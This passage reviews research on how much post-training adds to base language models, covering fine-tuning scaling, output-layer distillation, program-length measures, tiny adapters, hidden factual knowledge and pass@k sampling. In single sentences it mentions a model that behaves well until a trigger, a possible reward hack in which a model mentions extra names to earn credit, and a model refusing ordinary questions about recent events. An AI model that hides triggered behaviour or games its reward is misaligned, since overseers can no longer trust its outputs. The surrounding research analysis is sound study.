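The chicken experiment bears on what it means for a model to be able to do something. After the edit, the model still reasoned well if the researchers supplied "Okay", but its probability of writing that word after the blank line had dropped from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, or about once in two million such answers. No practical sampling test would have found that the model could open an answer this way, even though it could still reason well when given the word.

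The openings also affected refusals. On a test of safe and unsafe requests, "I'm sorry" made Olmo's base model refuse both kinds. The opening that worked for maths made it refuse more selectively, closer to the official aligned versions, and only 0.2% of its answers to unsafe requests were harmful. When "Okay" was followed by a comma instead of the full stop and blank line, 42.4% were harmful.

The reasoning examples came from other models, so the two tokens partly elicit an ability that developers deliberately put into the base model. A base model trained without such examples may have much less ability to elicit. Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama 3.1 8B, and they cite earlier reports that reinforcement learning also does little for Llama models. They warn that their results cover only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and that the longer, multi-stage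 training used for commercial reasoning models may add abilities that no opening would elicit.

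## How much has to be added to a base model

Instead of prompting a base model, researchers can give it as little training as possible. An ability such as solving word problems takes a lot of information to specify, so if a base model gains it from a few examples, a few changed weights or a short prompt, most of that information must already have been in the model. Researchers have measured the amount of training in different ways, by counting examples, weights or bits.

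### Counting examples

LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens, roughly the length of War and Peace. The study's clearest evidence comes from training a second copy of the same base model, LLaMA 65B, on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. Human judges tended to prefer LIMA's answers. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, training on more varied questions and on better answers both raised the helpfulness ratings ChatGPT gave the model's responses, while adding more examples did little.

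Critics soon pointed out that these results are all opinions about chat answers. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an early online critique, called the evidence "unusually bare" because it included no benchmark tests. It also argued that a few good examples can't make a base model safe, because a deceptive writer who behaves well until some trigger could equally have written them, and the model might be imitating that writer. But it conceded that the LIMA study only claimed a small dataset could tune a model "sufficiently", without defining the word. LIMA's 80% rate of safe responses might therefore be enough.

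Raghavendra and colleagues supplied the missing benchmarks. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples and fitted a power law to the scores:

P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, the whole training set. Every tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by about 1.35. The law can't hold indefinitely, since it would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples, but scores were still rising at 7,500.

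How much extra examples help depends heavily on the task. For the same model, ten times as many examples improve the score by about 35% in maths but only 10% in coding. On a test of following precise instructions, the improvement is 21% with a demanding dataset and 12% with an easier one. So the claim that a few examples are enough is roughly right only for some tasks.

Pretraining also affects how many examples a model needs. On the fitted curves, Llama 3 70B scores about 53% in maths after 100 examples, while the 8B model needs more than 2,000 to reach the same score. If the examples were the main source of the ability, the choice of base model shouldn't matter this much.

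Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the later gains to better reasoning, partly because total mistakes track reasoning mistakes more closely than formatting mistakes. But for Llama 3 8B in maths, the r² values are 0.98 for reasoning and 0.93 for formatting. Both are so high that they do little to show whether reasoning or formatting explains the gains. All of these results concern supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how reinforcement learning scales.

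### Elicitation without "superficial"

The Interconnects essay describes post-training as elicitation, though it accepts that more data helps. It compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams arrive with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during the season than from changing the chassis. The essay's example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on a set of tests rose from 35 to 48 between versions while most of the pretraining stayed the same.

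The essay objects to the word "superficial" partly because the term makes LIMA's result sound more general than it is. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. According to the essay, this is why Meta wouldn't train its own chat models on LIMA's data alone.

The main counterargument is that the use of very large datasets suggests post-training teaches specific skills. In the maths project OpenMathInstruct 2, performance kept improving as the number of examples grew to 14.3 million. According to the essay, however, most of the gain came early in training, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now achieves far more than those millions of examples did.

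This reply is weaker than it looks, because a model may attempt a reinforcement learning problem many times, so one problem isn't comparable to one supervised fine-tuning example. The essay's broad definition of post-training also includes mid-training, which can add a great deal of new text. And its default assumption that a skill appeared in the pretraining data makes the elicitation account hard to refute.

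### Changing only the last layer

Another approach is to restrict where training can change the network. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, allowed changes only to the output layer, the matrix that turns the network's final internal state into a score for each token. They left the layers that relate words to one another as they were after pretraining. They called whatever the output layer could learn "superficial knowledge", and the rest "deep".

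The layer was trained by distillation. The base model and the aligned model were given the same text, and training adjusted the base model's output layer until its next-token probabilities were as close as possible to the aligned model's. The text came from about 3,100 questions on maths, toxicity, safety and factual accuracy. The aligned models were Llama 2 Chat, which has had SFT and RLHF, and the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Qwen. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K.

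| Model | Base | New output layer only | Aligned | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% |

Changing only the output layer was enough to match the chat model on safety. For Llama 2 7B, the share of harmful requests whose responses got the most harmful rating fell from 66% to zero, the same as for the chat model. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the score rose from 34% to 66%, compared with 68% for the chat model.

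In one maths example, the base model added three prices per dozen without multiplying each by the number of dozens. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost", worked out all three amounts correctly, then added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chat got the sum right. Chen and colleagues see the structure as superficial and the addition as deep. But the change of style led the base model to the right calculation, so even a stylistic change can decide whether a model solves a problem.

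They also trained a small linear layer to predict how alignment had shifted Llama 2 7B's token scores, using only the base model's highest scores as input. Attaching this layer to the 13B base model raised that model's maths accuracy from 6.6% to 16.8%, a larger gain than the 7B model got from the same layer. This is good evidence of elicitation, because a layer whose only input is token scores can't do the arithmetic, and the larger model evidently had more ability to bring out.

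The experiment has two weaknesses as a measure of how much alignment adds. The output layer isn't small, with about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096) in Llama 2 7B. The base model may also be able to do more maths than this one layer can bring out, so the 53% is better read as a minimum of its ability.

### Measuring the addition in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these different units with one. They imagine a computer program that performs a task and can use a model's weights, and they ask how short it can be. They define task complexity as

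C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ }

T is the task, which is a range of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights, and P is any program. For grade-school maths, C(T_90% | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that gets 90% of the problems right with the model's help. C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score δ without the model. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information that the model contains about the task.

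In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small.

They build programs in three ways:

- **With a prompt:** the program stores instructions or worked examples and puts them before each question.
- **With data:** the program stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- **With parameters:** the program stores the weights of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training has already produced, and attaches them to the model.

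The first two kinds compress their text using the model itself. Arithmetic coding stores a text in about −log2(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gives to the text. If the model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.5, the text takes 200 bits, or 25 bytes. A token with a probability close to 1 adds almost no bits, so the length mainly reflects the less probable tokens.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the published figures are upper bounds. If a 5,000-bit program scores 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits, but a much shorter program might do just as well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the Python script and its stored data, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. They can't estimate C(T_δ), because that would require finding the shortest program that solves word problems without a language model, so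 they can't calculate how much information a model contains about the task.

### What 4,358 bits can contain

With no examples in the prompt, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%.

Most of those 545 bytes are probably code. The shortest programs in the study were mostly prompts, and the Python script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program is also a prompt, the prompt itself takes 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. Two worked examples totaling 300 tokens would fit if the model assigned the tokens an average probability of about 0.22.

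The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so 654 bits is about half a bit per question. The prompt can't contain the answers, and it is far too short to teach a model arithmetic or English. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. If that program was also a prompt, it added 36 bytes, which is too few to teach a model French.

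A short program is strong evidence that most of what a task requires is already stored in the model. But program length measures only how much someone added, and a small addition can still determine whether the model succeeds. Suppose a test requires every digit in an answer to be shifted up by three. A capable base model would score close to zero until someone put the rule in the prompt, and might then score close to 100%. The model could already do the arithmetic, but the rule would be new information that it couldn't have guessed.

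A couple of worked GSM8K examples mostly show the model that it should reason in steps and finish with a number. GSM8K has no secret rule for the examples to teach, so the natural interpretation is that they elicit an ability the model already has.

Counting bits also makes a text seem far easier for the base model to produce than counting samples does. If a text takes n bits to store, the model would write it about once in 2^n attempts. The model retrained on "chicken" in place of "okay" opens with "Okay" once in two million attempts, but storing that opening takes only about 21 bits, a negligible addition when measured by program length.

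### The 6.2-gigabyte program

SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, is at the other extreme. Its pretrained version reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 5 × 10^10 bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. The contrast with 545 bytes seems to show that some abilities need an enormous addition.

But 6.2 gigabytes is about the size of all SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each. The program was almost certainly a complete fine-tuned copy of the model, in which case it didn't need the original. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the whole maths training set at about 3 × 10^7 bits, under 4 megabytes. A program that stored that data and repeated the same training run exactly would produce the same weights and be more than 1,000 times shorter. The 6.2 gigabytes is therefore a very loose upper bound, and it depends more on how the program stored the change than on how much SmolLM3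 had to learn.

Even 4 megabytes of worked solutions could teach a model a good deal. The study checks this by starting the same methods from random weights instead of pretrained ones. For Olmo 3 7B, the best maths score was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained weights. The data can't supply the ability without pretraining, although it may still supply part of the ability.

### What changed after post-training

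In these experiments, post-training made long programs unnecessary. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, while for the post-trained versions of both models, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. Elicitation predicts this, since post-training has already made the improvement that the long program made in the pretrained model.

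It also raised the best score that any program reached. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following. Nothing the researchers added to the pretrained model got it close to 82.8%, which looks like evidence of new ability.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data could partly explain the effect, because for both models it included material from the GSM8K training set and examples built on the rules of the instruction-following test. They also count only the first stage of training as pretraining, so SmolLM3's gain includes the effect of a mid-training stage of 3.2 trillion tokens as well as post-training on 37.5 billion. And 58.4% isn't a proven ceiling, because under their definition a 6-gigabyte program could contain the post-trained weights and score 82.8%. The gap shows that the later stages supplied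 something that fine-tuning on one maths dataset did not, but it doesn't show which stage supplied it or whether it was new.

### The replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their measure to answer the earlier objections from Raghavendra and colleagues and similar ones from Lambert. They reply that the hypothesis doesn't require performance to level off quickly. A high enough target may take any amount of information, which is why their definition includes δ. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary photograph, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

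The reply rebuts the claim that a rising curve refutes the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis much harder to refute, because researchers haven't agreed on a value of δ or a program length at which it would fail. The power law and the task-complexity curve plot the same relationship, with the amount added measured in examples in one and in bits in the other. Both rise steeply at first and then slowly. Changing the units doesn't settle the original disagreement about whether the slow part counts as learning something new.

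They reply to Chen and colleagues that an output layer is a poor way to make a small addition. When they trained only that layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate, and other methods produced more accurate programs of the same length. They see no reason why knowledge must be reachable through a single linear layer to count as superficial. This seems right, so what Chen and colleagues call deep knowledge may also have been in the base model.

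### Thirteen parameters

Reinforcement learning has produced the smallest additions so far. Most work on small adapters uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that W' = W + AB. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA for reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported a reasoning gain of over 20% for about $9. But even the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 3 million parameters.

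Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It first breaks each weight matrix down into its strongest directions, written U, Σ and V. It then adds a change built only from those directions:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The P matrices are random and fixed, so training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share. The adapter uses these few numbers to strengthen or weaken combinations of what is already in the weights.

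Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% with 13 such numbers (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with adapters of the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that example answers force a model to absorb a lot of irrelevant detail, while a reward picks out what matters. In their view, so few numbers are enough because the model already stores the knowledge and only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

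Training a tiny adapter can still take a lot of computation. To set those 13 numbers, the model made about 90,000 attempts at problems, with four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes through the data.

The headline gain is also less impressive than it looks. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues list the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training, a figure they took from another study, and at 91.8% after training 13 parameters. The gain is therefore 15 points in one set-up and under 4 in the other, which suggests that much of the larger gain came from something like answer format. The harder tests are better evidence. The average across GSM8K and five harder tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% when every weight was trained.

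The main limitation for our question is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so we can't infer from its 13 parameters how much a base model would need. The closest thing to a base model in the results is a maths version of Qwen2.5 without the "Instruct" label, which needed more parameters. Its GSM8K score rose from 65.5% to 72.5% with 196 parameters and 90.2% with full training. With 392 parameters, which take up less than a kilobyte, it reached 86.0%, most of the gain from full training.

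Llama 3 models generally needed about ten times as many adapter parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the results with tiny adapters show how easily training can bring out skills the model has already practised, and would be a poor guide to tasks unlike anything in the pretraining data. The experiments cover only mathematics.

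## Whether post-training adds or recovers facts

A model can't work out the year a particular chemist entered a hall of fame the way it can work out a sum. If an aligned model reliably gives the right year and its base model doesn't, either the post-training data contained the year or the base model had stored it without producing it. Sampling many answers from the base model is the obvious test of which explanation is right, but it often gives the wrong result for facts.

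### Three reasons for a wrong answer

The fact may be absent from the model. Llama 3 8B has a knowledge cutoff of March 2023, so its pretraining can't have told it which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. (It was Miley Cyrus, with "Flowers".)

A model may also have stored a fact that it fails to recall when asked directly. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of code 57.95 in ICD-9-CM, a medical classification. An instruction-tuned model that answers directly gets the code's meaning wrong. A reasoning model recalls the chapter, then the codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the correct procedure, which is replacing a urinary catheter. Instruction-tuned models do much better on such codes when a prompt tells them to recall the hierarchy first.

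Or the model may retrieve the fact only sometimes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58.

Repeated sampling identifies facts that a model retrieves only some of the time, provided the answers are hard to guess. Finding stored facts that sampling misses requires a method that doesn't hint at the answer, such as prompting the model to recall related facts or checking whether it ranks the right answer above plausible wrong ones. If the model succeeds far more often than chance, the facts were already stored in it. Showing that a fact is absent is harder, because the model would also fail these tests on a fact that it stores but can't easily retrieve. The best evidence of absence comes from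 outside the model, such as an event that happened after the training data was collected, or a search of that data that doesn't find the fact.

### Teaching a model the news

Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff. For each event they wrote a direct question, like the one about Spotify, and a multi-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a copy they had fine-tuned on older material so that it would recall the relevant event and then reason in steps. They supplied the new events either by supervised fine-tuning on the direct questions and answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

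| Model | New events | Direct | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 8 | 12 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 65 | 37 |
| Base | In the prompt | 49 | 34 |
| Reasoning-trained | None | 32 | 27 |
| Reasoning-trained | Fine-tuned | 81 | 55 |
| Reasoning-trained | In the prompt | 86 | 71 |

SFT can insert facts, but the models had trained on the direct questions, so those scores mostly measure memorisation. Both models did much worse on the multi-step questions, which test whether a model can use what it has memorised.

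Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason helps it absorb new facts and use them. Their fine-tuning results give little support for this. The reasoning-trained model was already 15 points ahead on multi-step questions before it had seen any of the events. Fine-tuning on the events added 28 points to its score and 25 to the other model's, which is no real difference on 100 questions. When the event was in the prompt instead, the gains were 44 and 22 points. Reasoning training seems to have helped the model use facts in its prompt much more than facts in its weights.

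The starting scores are also odd. Training on older material raised the direct score from 8% to 32% on events supposedly missing from the model's training data. Some answers must have been guessable, or in the pretraining data after all. For example, a model trained on text about who was popular in early 2023 has a fair chance of naming that year's most streamed artist.

The form of the training text also matters. When Raghavendra and colleagues continued the base model's pretraining on plain descriptions of the events for three passes, it scored 35% on direct questions and 16% on multi-step ones. The version trained on questions and answers scored higher, but its training had covered half of the test. The researchers left out Meta's official instruction-tuned model because it refused to answer questions about events after its cutoff, and their attempts to train it to stop refusing degraded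 its behaviour.

### What new facts do to old ones

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), an earlier paper by Zorik Gekhman and other colleagues, varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers to other questions rose linearly. The paper presents this as support for the view that models get most of their facts from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently.

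One possible explanation is that training a model on unfamiliar facts also teaches it, more generally, to give answers its existing knowledge doesn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites two earlier findings consistent with this. Fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions in the same way as the unfamiliar examples they were trained on, and they become more likely to produce newly learned names even where those names are irrelevant.

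So a developer can add facts by SFT, but the process is slow and degrades some of the model's existing knowledge. Still, the fine-tuned weights contain knowledge that didn't come from pretraining. This refutes the strictest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, that all knowledge comes from pretraining, but not the weaker version, that almost all of it does.

### Recognising an answer without ever giving it

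The B58 example comes from an attempt to measure what a model has stored separately from what it writes. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected correct and incorrect answers, scored every one of them, and defined the model's knowledge as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

K depends on where the scores come from. They can come from the model's output, such as the probability it assigns to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is right. They can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal state after a question and an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on questions that were not in the test. If the probe gives a higher K than any output-based score, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

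The question about the B58 had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by their probability put the correct one first in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

They ran the same comparison on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

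Gekhman and colleagues also drew 1,000 answers to each question from the model, and for 56% of the questions all the answers were wrong. They then added the right answer to the list by hand. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked it above all the wrong answers, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model gave the right answer a probability below 0.01.

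Some of these cases may be luck. If a model's samples contain only four different wrong answers, as with the B58, a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five. But luck wouldn't explain why the probe's advantage held for every model and every type of question.

Stored facts can be so hard to sample because recognition is easier than recall. To write an answer, the model has to favor the answer's first token over those of every other plausible name, given only the question, whereas ranking an answer only requires it to recognize that the question and answer fit together. Recall can also work in only one direction. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) and Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer the question that leads from B to A.

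Drawing many samples can therefore both overstate and understate a model's factual knowledge. With 1,000 samples, the three models produced at least one right answer to 44% of the questions. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability gave a right answer only 22% of the time, and using the probe to choose raised this only to 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining successes were guesses. The same samples also missed the 7% to 9% of facts that the probe identified.

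All three models had already been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether alignment hides facts or reveals them. A base model might have more hidden knowledge or less.

### Reasoning as a way of remembering

Written reasoning recovers some of these facts, which is surprising because a question like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hybrid models, which can answer with or without reasoning first. Both modes use the same weights, so any difference must come from retrieval. On two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, reasoning raised pass@k at every k up to 100 for both Gemini 2.5 models and for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's score on one set nearly doubled at some values of k. Questions labelled as complex didn't benefit more than simple ones.

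Part of the effect doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On the harder question set, its accuracy on a single attempt was 20.6% with no reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. On the easier set, the figures were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. Writing the phrase only once helped less. Every extra token gives the network another pass through its layers before it answers, and the model seems to use these extra passes to search its memory. On the harder set, the benefit shrank once the filler ran past about 2,000 tokens.

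The content of the reasoning also helps. For example, Gemini listed the first nine kings before it named the tenth. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning, deleted any statement that identified the answer to the question, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. However, the right name could still appear in the remaining statements, so some of the improvement may be copying.

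False facts recalled during reasoning do similar harm. On the easier set, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained among different attempts at the same question.

More attempts with more variety could also produce more lucky guesses. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which separates facts that a model has encoded from facts that it hasn't, suggests that lucky guesses aren't the full explanation. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't give directly, but only 5% to 15% of the facts they hadn't encoded (up to 20% in another passage). Better guessing alone should have helped with both.

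These experiments show how reasoning affects recall, but not how post-training affects it, because both sides of the comparison use the same trained model.

### How much a prompt can recover

Zhang and colleagues compared eight instruction-tuned models with reasoning models from the same families. On MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test of medical codes, the reasoning models scored an average of 16 points higher when both answered directly. With a prompt to recall the code hierarchy first, the average gap fell to 2 points.

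The prompt narrowed the gap partly by making some reasoning models worse. But even compared with reasoning models without the prompt, instruction-tuned models with it were less than 3 points behind. The prompt names no codes and gives no answers, so most of the facts behind the reasoning models' lead were already in the instruction-tuned models.

They also tested the base model for one family, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MedConceptsQA, based on the majority answer from three runs.

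| Version | Direct answer | Free explanation | Hierarchy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 |
| Instruction-tuned | 37.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Reasoning | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

With the right prompt, the base model scored higher than the instruction-tuned version did when answering directly, and closed 18 of the 26 points between it and the reasoning model. Its starting score was no better than guessing among four options, so some of that improvement may only come from giving answers in the expected form. The remaining 8 points could reflect facts that post-training added, or facts the base model already had but this prompt didn't elicit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing released models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

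Distillation did surprisingly badly, given that the teacher is strong on this test. In a sample of 40 wrong answers, the distilled model usually wrote "wait" and similar words but never really gave up its first idea.

### Rewarding a model for remembering

RLVR usually trains models on maths and code, which doesn't automatically make them good at recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models still answered trivia questions better when told to "think step-by-step", though they don't need that prompt for maths. It also found that RLVR on trivia questions can improve their recall. That result doesn't show whether the models learned a way of searching their existing knowledge or just saw more facts.

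Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate adding facts from recovering them. They selected 731 questions that Qwen3-8B-Instruct got wrong in all three attempts and whose subject and answer never appear near each other in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text. They trained the model on these questions, which stood in for facts absent from pretraining. They then tested it on 208 questions that it had also got wrong three times, but whose subject and answer appear together in Dolma more than 100 times. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so the training questions could not reveal any test answers.

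After reinforcement learning, the model correctly answered 21 of the 208 test questions (10.1%). After supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions, it answered two. A larger Qwen model reached 7.05% with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with supervised fine-tuning. Training on fresh attempts mattered most. Fine-tuning the 8B model once on its own correct answers brought its score to only 2.4%, but repeating the cycle of sampling, filtering and training brought it to 9.6%, about as good as full reinforcement learning.

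Two features of the design may inflate the result. First, three wrong answers don't show that the model can't recall a fact, because a model that gets a question right one time in five fails three times in a row about half the time. The low scores after supervised fine-tuning suggest this explains little of the result, unless that training itself damaged recall. Second, and more worrying, the reward counted a response as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, so the model could have learned to mention more names.

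Even if we take the result at face value, the model still couldn't produce 90% of the test facts. Either reinforcement learning recovers only a small part of what a model has stored, or many of these facts were never stored. Qwen's training data may differ from Dolma, and a model doesn't retain everything it is trained on.

### Counting what a model gains and loses

A model's average score doesn't change if post-training teaches it to answer 100 questions and makes it fail 100 others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers question by question for almost 30 pairs of models, where each pair is one model before and after a stage of training. It counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly only before that stage, and as backward transfer if the model answered it correctly only after.

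Most of their tests are multiple-choice, where lucky guesses create false changes. Two models that flip a coin on every yes-or-no question will appear to forget 25% of them. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. If it gets a share a of the questions right, then lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. The forgetting expected from luck alone is

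F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

and they subtract this from the observed figure. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, and 10% of the questions went from right to wrong. F_chance is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper puts the answer to this example at about 6%, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The correction for gains works the same way.

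Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting (moderate means 10% to 20% of questions), which was highest in the culture and general knowledge categories. Its gains were mostly in maths. Reasoning training that started from a base model, by SFT or reinforcement learning, produced larger gains in maths and logic, but forgetting was moderate for knowledge and high for culture. Further reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model had little effect with a small dataset and mixed effects with a large one.

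So the losses were mostly on questions about facts, and the gains were mostly on questions about skills. This is consistent with the results on medical codes, which are arranged in a hierarchy that a model can follow to the answer. Questions about customs or popular culture have less structure for a model to reason through.

Harmon and colleagues do not assume that a forgotten question means the model has lost the fact. When they read the answers, they found that some models had stopped following instructions, for instance by replying with a number from the options when the test required a letter. They also warn that many gains probably reflect better elicitation. The base models' prompts included a few examples before each question, while the instruction-tuned models' prompts had no examples but included a request to reason, so the prompts differed as well as the weights.

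Their correction also doesn't account for facts that a model retrieves only sometimes. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question on a four-option test correctly, both before and after training. If it answers each question once before training and once after, 21% of the questions will look forgotten and another 21% will look newly learned. The correction removes 3 points, so 18% of the questions still look forgotten even though the model hasn't changed. Averaging over several runs, as Harmon and colleagues recommend, would make that 18% more stable but no smaller. Running the original model twice and comparing the two sets of answers would show how much to subtract.

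## Sampling base models many times

Repeated sampling is an unreliable test of facts but works better for maths and code. Yue and colleagues used it to ask whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They compared pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, for k up to 1,024.

### Base models overtake at large k

The mathematics experiments compared base models with RLVR versions that other groups had released. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a maths version of the 7B model. Most of the RLVR versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers. Two others, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, were known for good results on AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. The six tests ranged from GSM8K to the 30 AIME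 problems of 2024.

Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, with no worked examples, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and drew 128 samples per problem on most tests and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC competitions.

The RLVR models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models' scores rose faster as the number of attempts increased, and they eventually overtook the RLVR models on every test. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME, the base model overtook an RLVR model that had led by nearly 30 points at one attempt. Code and image-based maths problems gave the same pattern, although the starting models there had already had some post-training.

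Yue and colleagues list the AIME problems that each 7B model solved at least once. The base model solved 23 of the 30, and the RLVR model solved 19, all among those 23. In a similar list of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and its RLVR version solved 20, including one that the starting model had failed. These lists would change somewhat in a second run, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has only a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024.

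### Watching the range narrow during training

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and held out 821 others for testing. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of RLVR that samples several attempts at a problem and scores each one against the group's average. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
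|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

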